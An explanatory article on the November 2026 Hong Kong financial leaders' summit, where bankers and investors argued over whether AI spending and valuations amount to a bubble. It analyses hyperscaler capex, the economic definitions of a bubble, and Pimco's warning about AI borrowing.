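# The dispute over AI valuations at the Hong Kong financial leaders' summit, November 2026

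## The Hong Kong summit and the state of markets on 3 November 2026

The Global Financial Leaders' Investment Summit is a yearly meeting of bankers, investors and regulators in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which does most of a central bank's work in the territory, organises it. At the fifth summit, on 3 November 2026, several prominent people in finance disagreed in public about artificial intelligence (AI). Technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the data centres and chips that AI needs, and are borrowing heavily to do it. David Solomon of Goldman Sachs, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley and Jon Gray of Blackstone defended the boom. Emmanuel Roman of Pimco, John Connaughton of Bain Capital and other investors warned of too much borrowing and of share prices that companies' profits might never justify.

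By the time of the summit, technology shares had been falling for weeks, and in October bond yields had reached their highest level in more than 20 years.

### The programme

The HKMA has held the summit every year since 2022, and the format barely changes. Its notice for the previous edition, *2025 Global Financial Leaders’ Investment Summit* (2025), lists a welcome dinner on the first evening, the main summit on the second day and an investment forum on the third. Attendance seems to have fallen slightly, if the official counts are comparable. The 2023 summit drew over 350 leaders, according to HKMA's *Global Financial Leaders' Investment Summit*, and the authority expected around 300 in 2025. *投資峰會匯聚國際金融領袖* (2026), from Hong Kong's Information Services Department, puts the 2026 figure at 280, including about 120 chairs or chief executives of financial institutions.

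The organisers chose "Rethinking the Playbook" as the English theme for 2026, and the programme began on 2 November with a dinner at The Henderson, an office tower, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Summit Draws About 280 Finance Leaders Before Investor Forum* (2026). The dinner included a technology panel with a co-founder of the robot maker AgiBot and Yang Zhilin, founder of the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI.

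The main summit followed on 3 November at the Four Seasons Hotel. 香港中通社's *國際金融領袖投資峰會主峰會將在香港舉行 雲集280位領袖* (2026), a news agency's preview, gives the fullest account of the day's plan. Eddie Yue, the HKMA's chief executive, would welcome the guests, John Lee, Hong Kong's chief executive, would give a speech, and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng would speak by video. Yue would then chair a panel of four senior mainland officials, from the central bank, the banking regulator, the securities regulator and the foreign exchange administration. The investors' and bankers' sessions came after that. They covered, among other things:

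- whether a mix of public and private investments is still the best way to build a portfolio (anyone can buy public investments on an exchange, while private ones are deals with selected investors);
- whether greed or fear had driven the recent swings in the market;
- how large financial institutions can cope with wars, inflation, high interest rates and fast-changing technology all at once;
- the opportunities and hidden risks of investing in computing power for AI;
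- whether AI can raise productivity as much as the digital revolution did.

The organisers had put the AI question on the programme. EconoTimes' *Blackstone's Jon Gray Expects AI Demand to Spur More Tech Fundraising* (2026) reported that the HKMA's schedule had Gray on the panel about public and private markets and listed a separate session called "War for compute", on the growth of computing capacity and the spending cycle behind it. "Compute" is the industry's word for processing power.

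The hosts also treated AI as a major topic. Lee told the audience that AI was rewriting the rules of global finance, according to Now財經台's *【領袖峰會】余偉文：峰會讓各界深入思考如何應對未來風險* (2026). Paul Chan, Hong Kong's financial secretary, met reporters afterwards and picked out three themes: the mainland regulators' account of their policies, the need to rethink investment strategy while capital stays expensive, and AI. According to the Information Services Department, Chan described participants as optimistic about AI's long-run potential but concerned about whether such huge investment would produce real returns.

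A separate invitation-only forum, "Conversations with Global Investors", closed the event on 4 November. The HKMA ran it jointly with the Securities and Futures Commission, Hong Kong's market regulator, and the Hong Kong Academy of Finance. More than 20 investors spoke on subjects including wealth management, opportunities in Asia and using AI to manage portfolios, according to 信報財經新聞's *投資峰會丨為期三天峰會吸引逾300位與會者* (2026). That report's count of more than 300 participants covers all three days, which is probably why it exceeds the 280 for the main summit. The HKMA's schedule also listed a session called "Investing in the AI Economy" at 10:45 a.m. Hong Kong time on 4 November.

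### The speakers and their firms

News reports described the dispute partly as one between banks and investors, so it helps to know what each kind of firm does.

An investment bank earns fees by arranging share sales, bond sales and mergers for companies. When a company wants to raise money by selling shares or bonds, the bank underwrites the sale, which means it sets a price, finds buyers and takes a cut. The bank collects its fee when the deal closes, whatever happens to the shares or bonds later.

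An asset manager invests money for pension funds, insurers, governments and private savers, who usually pay it a yearly percentage of the sum it manages. They can take their money elsewhere if the returns are poor. A private equity firm is an asset manager that buys whole companies or large stakes in them, often with a lot of borrowed money, and tries to sell them at a profit some years later.

Most large firms fall into more than one category. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley have big asset management arms, and Blackstone, which became known for private equity, also lends and invests in AI infrastructure. The positions below, other than Connaughton's, come from AsiaOne's *Big-ticket tech deals need to keep pace with AI boom* (2026), a news report on the day's speeches, and from the HKMA's programme.

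| Speaker | Position | Main business of the firm |
|---|---|---|
| David Solomon | Chief executive, Goldman Sachs | Investment banking and trading |
| Ted Pick | Chief executive, Morgan Stanley | Investment banking and wealth management |
| Jon Gray | President and chief operating officer, Blackstone | Asset management, including private equity |
| Daniel Pinto | Vice chairman, JPMorgan | Banking of all kinds, including investment banking |
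| Peng Zhao | Chief executive, Citadel Securities | Trading: the firm stands ready to buy and sell securities all day |
| Emmanuel Roman | Chief executive, Pimco | Asset management, mostly in bonds |
| John Connaughton | A senior leader of Bain Capital; reports differ on the exact title | Private equity and other investments |

Gray is sometimes counted among the "heads" of the three firms that defended the boom, but is president and chief operating officer, a post below chief executive. Bain Capital is a different company from the consultancy Bain & Company.

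### What the technology companies are spending

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on things it will use for years. For AI, that means data centres, chips, power supply and other equipment. Most of it comes from the hyperscalers, the companies that run data centres on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle.

Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after running costs and capex. Suppose a company has $150 billion left after running costs and spends $170 billion on data centres. Its free cash flow is minus $20 billion, and it has to cover the shortfall from savings, by borrowing, or by selling new shares to investors.

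The same company can still report a large profit, because accounting rules spread the cost of long-lived equipment over the years it is used. If the data centres last five years, only $34 billion of the $170 billion counts against the first year's profit. The company then reports a profit of $116 billion, before tax and any charge for older equipment, in a year when it ran short of cash. People who worry about AI spending therefore tend to look at cash flow first. The rest of the cost reduces profit in later years, when the company needs enough revenue from AI to cover it.

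Big technology companies' combined spending is set to exceed $730 billion in 2026, up from about $700 billion, according to AsiaOne. The lower figure is presumably an earlier estimate for 2026, since these companies spent far less than that in 2025.

The longer forecast comes from the credit rating agency S&P. According to AsiaOne, S&P expected in October that six American companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Oracle, Meta and SpaceX) would spend more than $7 trillion on data centres and other AI-related capital investment between 2025 and 2030, and would have negative free cash flow until at least 2027.

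S&P's forecast of $7 trillion over six years averages nearly $1.2 trillion a year, but spending in the early years is well below that. Even if the companies spent $730 billion in both 2025 and 2026, a generous assumption for 2025, more than $5.5 trillion would remain for 2027 to 2030. That is about $1.4 trillion a year, almost twice the 2026 level. The $7 trillion and $730 billion figures may not cover exactly the same companies, so this is a rough guide. Still, the forecast clearly implies that most of the spending had yet to happen when the speakers met in Hong Kong.

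Companies with negative free cash flow need outside money, and in early November it was still available. Alphabet put €6 billion of bonds on sale the day before the main summit. On 26 October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone had announced a $63 billion financing for Broadcom AI chips and networking equipment that the AI company Anthropic will lease. According to EconoTimes, the three banks arrange the first-lien debt, which has first claim on the collateral in a default, and Blackstone committed to second-lien debt, which ranks behind it and is therefore riskier. Two of the firms on stage in Hong Kong were parties to this deal, one of the largest AI debt deals so far.

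Technology companies in the Asia-Pacific region raised $125.8 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, up from $36 billion a year earlier, according to LSEG data cited by AsiaOne. Chip and AI deals drove the increase, including a $9.8 billion share listing by the Chinese chipmaker CXMT.

### The October sell-off

In *Fortune*, *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) described several earlier scares among investors over AI. Some investors issued warnings each time the chipmaker Nvidia's market value passed another trillion dollars. In early 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek raised doubts about whether AI needed so much hardware. In 2026 the worries included the Iran war, a slump in South Korean shares and "circular" deals, in which AI companies fund one another. Each time, company earnings kept growing and share prices eventually reached new records.

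In October 2026, worries that trillions of dollars of AI spending might not pay off focused on the companies with the most debt. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, tumbled, and the price of its credit default swaps, a form of insurance against a borrower's failure to repay, surged. On 14 October the research firm Gartner calculated that owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion of revenue in total through 2030 to cover their capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return.

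Rising interest rates made all of this worse. The Iran war and higher oil prices had pushed up bond yields, and the US Federal Reserve was raising rates again to bring down inflation. Higher rates hurt AI companies by making new borrowing more expensive and by lowering their valuations, the prices that the market puts on them, usually compared with their sales, profits or expected cash flow. When investors can earn more from a safe bond, they pay less today for money that will arrive far in the future. A payment of $100 in ten years is worth about $68 now at an interest rate of 4%, but only about $56 at 6%. A company whose profits lie mostly in the 2030s therefore loses more value when rates rise than one that earns its money this year.

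Some on Wall Street did not think the October fall meant much. Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, told CNBC that investors had repeatedly taken signs of weakness for the end of the boom, and that the market had then reached new highs. He considered CoreWeave's unsecured debt among the riskiest parts of the AI build-out, and therefore a poor guide to the rest. Ma reports that strong earnings at suppliers such as Taiwan Semiconductor pointed to robust demand. But Greenhaus did not expect AI companies to be able to finance themselves indefinitely as rates rose, and he said he did not know whether rates had already reached the breaking point or would have to rise another quarter or half of a percentage point.

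CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told staff that the company's backlog of contracts was more than enough to service its debts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also backed the company. Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave, so Huang's support is weaker evidence than an outsider's.

How far the market had fallen by 3 November depends on the measure. By convention, a correction is a fall of 10% or more from a recent high, and a bear market is a fall of 20% or more. Both terms are defined by the size of the fall, whereas the speakers in Hong Kong used "bubble" in different senses. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies weighted heavily towards technology, was reportedly more than 10% below its high, which would put it in a correction. EconoTimes put the S&P 500, the broader index of large American companies, about 3% below its peak, even though about 60% of its members were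 in bear markets.

That last combination is possible because the biggest companies have the most weight in the index. For example, two companies might make up 60% of the total value of a ten-company index. If those two rise by 10% and the other eight fall by 20%, the index loses only 2%, although eight of its ten members are in a bear market.

The gap between the two indices is harder to explain. Many of the same giant companies dominate both, so a fall of more than 10% in one would normally pull the other down by more than 3%. The Nasdaq figure is less well documented and deserves some caution. AsiaOne reported that Pick described early signs of US markets coming close to a correction, with most stocks in the major indices down by nearly 10%, which puts his description somewhere between the two figures.

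## What counts as a bubble

People who argue about an AI bubble are often arguing about four different questions: whether share prices are too high, whether they will fall soon, whether companies are wasting much of the money they put into data centres, and whether the technology will disappoint.

Suppose a company builds data centres and rents them out to AI developers. Any one of the four claims can be true of it while the other three are false:

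- Its shares trade at $150, although the cash it will earn for shareholders justifies only $100. The technology works, the data centres make money, and the price drifts sideways for ten years while profits catch up. The price was too high, but nothing else went wrong.
- Its shares trade at a fair $100. A war breaks out, frightened investors sell, and the price drops to $75 within a month before recovering.
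- Its shares trade at $100 because investors value its older business at $130 and have already deducted $30 for data centres that they expect to stand half empty. They turn out to be right. The company wasted its money, but the share price was fair, and customers are happily using AI in other companies' data centres.
- AI never gets much better than it is today. Investors expected no more than that when they paid $100, and the data centres earn their keep on ordinary computing work.

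In practice the claims are connected. If AI disappoints, many data centres will probably lose money, and share prices based on the expectation of profit will fall. But the dispute in 2026 was mostly about prices, timing and waste, and hardly about the technology itself. In *Is It a Bubble?* (2025), a memo to clients, the investor Howard Marks wrote that he had not met anyone who doubted that AI could be one of the biggest technological developments ever.

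### Definitions from economics

Economists usually start from fundamental value, which is what a share is worth given the cash its owner can expect to receive. Shiller (2013), in *Speculative Asset Prices*, Robert Shiller's Nobel lecture, gives the simplest version of the formula. Written out, it is:

P = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

P is the price; D₁, D₂ and so on are the dividends investors expect after one year, two years and so on; and r is the yearly return they require. On this view, a bubble is a price well above the right-hand side of the equation.

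Nobody can observe the right-hand side. If dividends grow at a steady rate g for ever, the sum simplifies to D₁/(r − g). With a first dividend of $5, a required return of 8% and growth of 3%, the share is worth $100. With growth of 5% it is worth about $167. Two careful analysts, one expecting 3% growth and the other 5%, will therefore disagree about whether a share priced at $140 is in a bubble or undervalued.

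Shiller's best-known work compared American share prices with the dividends companies later paid. He concluded in 1981 that prices moved far more than the formula could explain. Critics attacked the statistics, and the lecture leaves it to economists to decide who was right. Shiller defines a bubble by how people behave. News of rising prices creates enthusiasm, which spreads from person to person and draws in buyers "despite doubts about the real value of the investment". He does not think a bubble has to end in a sudden burst.

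Eugene Fama, who received the Nobel prize in the same year as Robert Shiller, doubts that bubbles exist in any useful sense. According to WNIN (2013), an American public radio station, he reasons that prices reflect the collective wisdom of everyone in the market, so investors would stop buying shares that were clearly overpriced. Shiller's predictions of the dot-com and housing crashes did not impress Fama, who said journalists look for whoever happened to be right. He said he would be convinced if Shiller could predict the next ten, which Shiller thought he could probably do if he lived long enough.

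### Testing Fama's objection

In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) quote the definition of a bubble in Fama's Nobel lecture, an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and ask whether investors could have predicted such declines.

The 2019 paper "Bubbles for Fama" searched American share prices from 1926 to 2014 for industries that had at least doubled in two years and beaten the overall market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude industries that were merely recovering from a slump, it also required a gain of at least 50% over five years. It found 40 of these run-ups. In 21 of them the industry then crashed, which the paper defined as a fall of 40% or more from any point in the next two years.

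Fama was right about average returns. The 21 industries that crashed lost an average of 42% over the two years after the run-up, while the other 19 gained an average of 46%. The average return across all 40 was roughly zero, about the same as the overall market in those periods, so an investor who sold every industry that had doubled would have gained little. Health shares, for example, doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for three more years.

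The odds of a crash are another matter, and they climb steeply with the size of the run-up:

| Minimum gain over two years, in total and relative to the market | US industries that then crashed | Industries in other countries that then crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 36% |
| 100% | 53% | 50% |
| 150% | 80% | 67% |

Over any two-year period, a US industry picked at random had a 14% chance of crashing. So a very large price rise does indicate a higher risk of a crash, but not when it will happen. In the 21 US crashes, prices peaked about six months after the industry met the test, having risen by another 30% on average.

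Greenwood and colleagues also looked at other information investors had at the time. Run-ups that ended badly were more likely to have rising volatility, heavy issues of new shares, bigger gains among young companies than old ones, and a price path that steepened towards the end. These features helped predict returns as well as crashes, which is more direct evidence against Fama. Heavy trading did not help, because it was common whether or not a run-up ended badly.

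The main weakness is the sample. Advisor Perspectives (2017), a publication for financial advisers, noted that it is small and that its 40 cases are not independent. Four of them are technology industries in the late 1990s, which most people would call a single bubble. Only 15 American run-ups reached 150%, so the 80% in the table means 12 crashes. The foreign data help by adding 107 run-ups and 53 crashes, but many of those happened during the same worldwide booms.

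At least one of the warning signs was present in 2026. *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that SpaceX's share listing in June was the largest ever, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed to go public.

### Debt and profits: the argument in June and July 2026

Some of the most prominent warnings before the summit were not about share prices. On 30 June 2026 Tobias Adrian, head of the monetary and capital markets department at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), spoke at a European Central Bank forum in Sintra, Portugal. According to 李, in *AI最大风险不是泡沫，而是“借钱狂奔”！IMF发出警告*, Adrian did not think AI shares were necessarily in a bubble. Prices had just dropped while profits kept beating forecasts, so shares had become cheaper relative to profits. In a typical bubble, investors buy almost anything connected with the new technology, but chipmakers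 had soared while software companies slumped.

Adrian was more worried that the hyperscalers were selling long-term bonds to buy chips that age quickly. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for ten years and spends it on chips that are obsolete after five. In the sixth year it still owes the $10 billion and needs new chips. If the first chips did not earn enough to cover both, the company is left with the debt and no useful equipment. ChannelNews reported that Adrian saw a second layer of borrowing, by the investors who buy AI assets.

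Slok (2026), a paper for the same forum by Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, presents long-term debt as less of a concern. It argues that a data centre with a useful life of 20 years suits a pension fund that has to pay out over 20 years, and that such lenders are a much safer source of funding than bank depositors, who can withdraw their money overnight. This is a good answer to the fear of a bank run but a weaker answer to Adrian, because a patient lender still needs the borrower to earn enough to repay the debt. A useful life of 20 years is also plausible for the building but far too long for the chips inside it.

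The IMF became much more worried about the AI boom within a year. In October 2025 its chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, compared the boom with 1999 but was reassured that cash-rich companies were not financing it with debt. He said a fall in share prices would hurt shareholders but not necessarily spread to the banks (Carrier Management, 2025). By October 2026 the IMF was calling an AI correction one of the top risks to markets and warning that $1.4 trillion of circular deals could make it worse (Stan, 2026).

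Ludovic Subran, chief economist of the insurer and asset manager Allianz, shared Adrian's concern about debt but was more critical of share prices. On 3 July Subran called AI revolutionary but saw some "irrational exuberance" in market expectations of its effect on productivity. 董 reports in *资管巨头：市场对AI生产力的期望过于乐观* that, in Subran's view, bond investors had become more careful about the hyperscalers, while shareholders behaved as if there were no limit.

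The fullest exchange of arguments came later that month, when strategists at the investment research firm BCA Research debated each other in a webcast. 赵 presents both sides in *AI牛市走到十字路口！华尔街罕见上演多空大辩论*.

Peter Berezin and Arthur Budaghyan argued that American shares were in an "earnings bubble". Shares can look reasonably priced relative to current profits even though those profits will not last. A $100 share with $5 of yearly profit costs 20 times earnings, but if profit falls back to $2.50, the buyer has paid 40 times that lower profit.

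Part of their case rests on the accounting for chips. Suppose a chipmaker spends $3 billion making chips and sells them to a hyperscaler for $10 billion. The chipmaker books a $7 billion profit at once. The hyperscaler spreads its $10 billion over five years, so it records a cost of only $2 billion in the first year. Together the two companies report $5 billion of extra profit, although they have $3 billion less cash. The effect reverses when purchases slow, because the hyperscaler is still recording the cost of old chips while the chipmaker has fewer new sales. Berezin also thought AI might be like electricity, which made companies more efficient but not necessarily more profitable, since their competitors had it too.

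Juan Correa and Noah Weisberger replied that computing power was still scarce. The hyperscalers' backlog of cloud orders had grown by about $750 billion in two quarters, rents for the newest chips had risen all year, and cloud contracts were worth roughly twice as much per megawatt as a year earlier. They also pointed out that hyperscalers' shares were near their cheapest in a decade relative to profits. The rents are their strongest evidence, because rents would be falling in a glut. The backlog is weaker evidence, because some of the largest customers depend on new investment to pay for their orders.

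Even so, Correa and Weisberger expected the spending boom to end, probably disruptively, but not yet. The two sides at BCA were therefore closer than their labels suggest, and much of their disagreement was about timing.

### Griffin, Marks and the comparison with 2000

On 20 October Ken Griffin, founder of the hedge fund Citadel, said that investors were "almost certainly" in an AI bubble. His businesses also include Citadel Securities, whose chief executive spoke in Hong Kong two weeks later. Even so, he sounded more optimistic than he had earlier in the year. He had called AI garbage in January, but by October he was predicting a golden era for entrepreneurs, according to TechSpot's *Citadel's Ken Griffin says investors are "almost certainly" in an AI bubble* (2026).

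Griffin argued that great changes in technology usually come with bubbles. Many dot-com companies had fanciful business plans and failed, but the survivors led their markets for decades. On the four claims, he thought that prices were too high and some of the money would be lost, but he expected the technology to succeed. He complained, however, that American companies had been uneven at getting value out of AI.

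This offers investors limited comfort, since they have to pick the survivors in advance. Marks's memo quotes Warren Buffett on the car industry, which transformed America even though only three of some 2,000 companies survived. 澎湃新闻's *三位华尔街大佬激辩AI泡沫* (2026) reported a different concern from Larry Fink, head of the asset manager BlackRock, who warned on 21 October that building data centres too slowly would keep computing expensive and endanger growth.

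Marks, who is co-chairman of the asset manager Oaktree Capital, had given a different answer on 18 October. In August 2025 he had placed American shares in the "early days" of a bubble, as Bloomberg's *Oaktree’s Marks Says Stocks Hint at ‘Early Days’ of a Bubble* (2025) reported. Now he said the market had not reached a true one. For Marks a bubble is mainly a state of mind, made up of irrational exuberance, recklessness and obliviousness to risk. Investors in October 2026 were certainly afraid of missing out, and the signs of recklessness were mixed. But they could hardly be oblivious when all of Wall Street was asking about a bubble. 华尔街见闻's *霍华德·马克斯：如果所有人都在谈论泡沫，那么泡沫可能还没破* (2026), which relays the interview from Bloomberg, sets this beside several comparisons with the dot-com boom. Together with BCA's figure, they point in different directions:

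| Measure | 2026 | Dot-com boom |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to next year's expected profits, five largest technology shares | about 23 | about 65, a month before the peak |
| Price relative to average profits over ten years, after inflation (CAPE) | about 41 | 44, the record |
| Price relative to next year's expected profits, S&P 500, with profit margins cut to their 2019 level | about 27 | about 26.5, March 2000 |
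| Companies needed to make up 21% of the S&P 500 | 3 | almost 10, October 1999 |

The first two measures give different results largely because they use different profits. The first uses analysts' forecasts for the coming year, which were very high in 2026. CAPE uses the average of the past ten years, most of them before the AI boom. CAPE is the better measure if the new profits are a bubble, and the first is better if they will last. The BCA comparison is a little unfair, because it seems to cut profit margins for 2026 but not for 2000.

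Michael O'Rourke, a strategist at JonesTrading, had another reason to distrust the low figure of 23. Companies that borrow heavily usually trade at lower multiples of their profits because their shares are riskier, so a lower multiple doesn't necessarily mean a share is cheaper. *How the AI trade is stirring dotcom-era jitters across global markets* (Zhang, 2026) cites Bank of America's finding that by June the gap between expensive and cheap shares had reached extremes last seen just before the dot-com crash.

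### Whether worry prevents a bubble

Marks's argument resembles Fama's. He argues that if enough people suspect prices are too high, they will hold back from buying, which will keep prices from rising too far.

The dot-com boom fits this view poorly, because the bubble kept growing after well-known people had publicly warned about it. Shiller drew attention to high share prices in December 1996, and prices then doubled before they fell. The Irish Times' *Is there an AI bubble?* (2025) recalls that Marks published a sceptical memo, *Bubble.com*, only months before the crash. Marks could fairly reply that a few famous warnings during a mania are different from a whole industry asking the question every day, and these examples do not show how worried the average investor was in 1999.

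A more basic problem is that worried investors can have good reasons to buy. Suppose an investor thinks a $100 share is worth only $60, but sees a 70% chance that it will reach $120 in the next few months and a 30% chance that it will drop to $60 straight away. The expected price is 0.7 × $120 + 0.3 × $60, or $102, so she buys. If many others reason this way, the price rises even though none of them thinks the share is worth that much. Their plan fails when they all try to sell at $120.

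Owen Lamont of Acadian Asset Management treats this pattern as a sign of a bubble. His four signs, as Lichtenberg lists them, are extreme overvaluation, a surge in share issues, a flood of new investors, and "bubble beliefs", meaning that investors admit prices are too high but still expect them to rise. Shiller's definition also allows for buyers who have doubts. The anxious talk of October 2026 is compatible with a bubble on either account.

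Professional investors are under particular pressure to stay invested. If prices typically rise another 30% before the peak, as they did in the American crashes that Greenwood and colleagues studied, a fund manager who sells early may look foolish for months and lose clients. 华尔街见闻 quotes the veteran investor Jim Paulsen as saying that in 2026 even someone who worries about technology shares cannot give them up, because they keep outperforming.

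So I​ would not treat worry as proof against a bubble.

Investors' caution may still keep a bubble smaller. That is closer to Marks's view that cautious investors would behave with restraint even if AI shares were in a bubble. The October sell-off fits that reading. But in an interview reported on 2 November, Marks said the sell-off had partly dispelled a belief that AI shares would never fall, according to 新浪财经's *橡树资本：AI狂热降温，当前转变属于健康调整* (2026). Investors who held that belief do sound somewhat oblivious.

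Worry is also poor evidence that a crash is coming. Fama's complaint about hindsight applies here, because people remember the warnings that came before 2000 and forget those that were followed by another good year.

Recklessness may be easier to check than obliviousness, since borrowing and share issues leave records. Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, cited such evidence in August when he saw "classic signs" of a bubble. Inexperienced investors were buying funds that use borrowed money to magnify the market's moves, he said, and companies could easily issue new shares. Dalio also called a bubble a matter of degree, which would mean there is no simple yes or no answer to whether one exists.

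## Pimco's warning that AI borrowing will outgrow the credit market

Pimco manages about $2.3 trillion, most of it in bonds. A bondholder receives interest and the original loan back, but nothing extra if the borrower does very well, so bond investors think mainly about what could stop a borrower from paying. Emmanuel Roman's warning in Hong Kong was about such a risk, the amount of money AI companies need to raise, and it could come true even if the technology succeeds.

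### Roman's argument

Roman spoke on a panel with Jon Gray of Blackstone. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. AI will need about $10 trillion of new financing over the next five years, or $2 trillion a year.
2. The US bond market, by comparison, is worth about $12 trillion.
3. At some point the amount becomes "too much".
4. When it does, something is "going to break".

The figures come from 钛媒体's news flash *PIMCO首席执行官：与AI相关的融资规模未来五年可能增至约10万亿美元* (2026). The two quoted phrases come from Caixin's *华尔街资管巨头：AI融资或走向过量 警惕转折下行* (2026), where they appear in English within the Chinese text.

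The weak step in Roman's argument is the inference that because AI borrowing is large, it will be too much for the credit market. A market can double in size without trouble if savings grow or investors move money from elsewhere. Neither report includes an amount or a year at which Roman thinks buyers would run out, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong.

金融界's *华尔街巨头激辩AI泡沫，融资热潮暗藏多重风险！* (2026) reports that he named a further rise in US interest rates, a wider war in the Middle East and a financial crisis in the euro area as events that might set off the trouble. These could do damage even if AI meets expectations. Sharma (2026), in *Why America’s debt binge is starting to matter*, argued in September that long-term rates decisively above 5% could derail the boom.

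A wider war would probably affect the market for AI debt through oil prices, inflation and interest rates, as the Iran war already had. Global inflation had risen by half a percentage point since the start of the Iran conflict, according to the *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks. A euro-area crisis might affect the market more directly, because European banks, insurers and funds would need their cash at home and buy less AI debt.

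Roman also called AI financing deals attractive and said more were coming for Pimco, according to AsiaOne. This is consistent with his warning. When many borrowers compete for money, a lender can ask for higher interest and better protection, so a careful lender may do well even if others lend too freely. His warning was about the total amount of borrowing and the weaker deals, and he was not advising anyone to stop lending to AI companies.

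### What the two numbers refer to

News reports differ on what the $10 trillion covers. In a 新浪财经 (2026) news flash, Roman predicts $10 trillion of AI-related *debt*, while 钛媒体 and Caixin write "financing", which also covers share sales. The difference matters because a company can't default on its shares.

Reading the $10 trillion as debt implies an implausibly large total. Goldman Sachs expected hyperscalers to fund roughly a third of their capex with debt in 2026 and about 35% in 2027, according to dwealth.news' *The AI Investment Story Moves from Equity to Debt*. If $10 trillion were a third of capex, the total would be $30 trillion in five years, twice the $15 trillion at the top of Ted Pick's range for AI capex.

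As a figure for everything AI companies will spend, $10 trillion is much easier to believe. Pimco's own long-term outlook for 2026 estimated that AI, defence and energy security together could add up to $14 trillion to global capital spending over five years, according to The Tribune, an Indian newspaper. An AI share of about $10 trillion would fit comfortably inside that. Other forecasts count different things:

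- Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, estimates $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032 in American data centres, their chips and their power supply.
- Tunguz (2026), in *Concrete, Silicon, & Leverage*, a blog post by a venture capitalist, puts the worldwide cost of new data centres at roughly $5 trillion over five years, and expects companies to borrow $4 trillion of it.

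| Forecast | What it covers | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunguz | Data centres worldwide, five years | $5 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | US data centres, chips and power, 2025–2032 | $10.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| Roman | AI financing worldwide, five years | $10 trillion | $2 trillion |
| Pimco's outlook | AI, defence and energy security worldwide, five years | up to $14 trillion | up to $2.8 trillion |

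S&P's forecast for six American companies averages nearly $1.2 trillion a year, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's figure.

Much of the gap between the two data-centre forecasts comes from how much capacity each author expects companies to build. Tunguz expects American capacity to grow by 45 gigawatts in five years. Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 after that. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price of about $41 billion per gigawatt, 45 gigawatts would cost less than $2 trillion and 183 gigawatts about $7.5 trillion.

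Roman's total is at the high end but does not require extraordinary growth. Goldman's researchers put worldwide AI investment in 2026 at more than $1 trillion. From there, spending would have to grow by about 24% a year to total $10 trillion over the following five years. If Van Nieuwerburgh's projection for 2026 holds, the five largest hyperscalers will have increased their capex by more than 40% a year since 2020.

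The $12 trillion is almost certainly the corporate bond market, which is about that size and is where AI companies sell their debt. US government bonds are worth more than twice that amount, and Tunguz's comparisons imply another $4.4 trillion in state and city bonds.

Roman was probably comparing all the money AI needs, worldwide and from every source, with one kind of debt in one country. Part of the $10 trillion will come from the companies' own cash and from selling shares. Some of the borrowing will be from banks and private lenders, and some will be abroad. The comparison therefore makes the problem look bigger than it is, though the problem may still be large.

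### The arithmetic of the debt

If companies borrowed the whole $10 trillion in the US corporate bond market over five years and repaid none of it in that time, and nobody else added to the market, it would grow from $12 trillion to $22 trillion, or by about 13% a year. At 6% interest, the new debt would cost $600 billion a year, which is most of what the largest hyperscalers are spending on capex in 2026.

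The result changes a lot with the share that is debt:

| Share of the $10 trillion that is debt | New debt | Growth of a $12 trillion market per year | Interest per year at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | $3.3 trillion | 5% | $200 billion |
| 70% | $7 trillion | 10% | $420 billion |
| All | $10 trillion | 13% | $600 billion |

Klaas Knot, a former president of the Dutch central bank, gave a similar estimate in October, when he told a conference in Shanghai that debt paid for about a third of AI investment, according to 证券时报's *全球AI投资热背后风险多大？* (2026). Growth of 5% a year is roughly how fast the American economy grows before adjusting for inflation. But if other companies' debt also grew by 5% a year, the whole market would have to expand by about 9% a year.

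Knot thought a third was probably the minimum, because such figures usually leave out commitments that companies do not report as debt. The 70% in the table is Tunguz's figure for the usual share of debt in a data centre project. Both figures can be right, because a hyperscaler may buy its chips with cash and rent a building that another company built with borrowed money. The hyperscaler then reports little debt, although the project as a whole has a lot.

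### AI borrowing in 2026

Until recently, the biggest technology companies could pay for all of this themselves. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the five largest hyperscalers together spent about $97 billion on capex in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. The paper projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed their operating cash flow for the first time. BIS economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) had expected this change, writing in *Financing the AI boom* in January that companies would have to turn from cash flow to debt, with private lenders playing a rapidly growing part.

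By the middle of the year AI accounted for nearly half of all new investment-grade bonds, the safer class of corporate debt, according to Fortune (2026). Oracle, Meta and Microsoft had all planned bond sales worth billions of dollars by the time of the summit. The most recent test of demand was Alphabet's €6 billion (nearly $7 billion) sale on 2 November. The bonds were sold in euros, so Alphabet was already looking beyond the American market. AI companies would need about 300 sales of that size to raise $2 trillion a year, or more than one every working day.

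Much of the borrowing is kept off companies' balance sheets. Van Nieuwerburgh's main example is Hyperion, a data centre for Meta. According to 许, in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*, Meta set up a joint venture with the private lender Blue Owl and kept a 20% stake. The venture borrowed $27 billion against about $30 billion of assets. Because Meta owns only a minority stake, this debt does not appear on its balance sheet.

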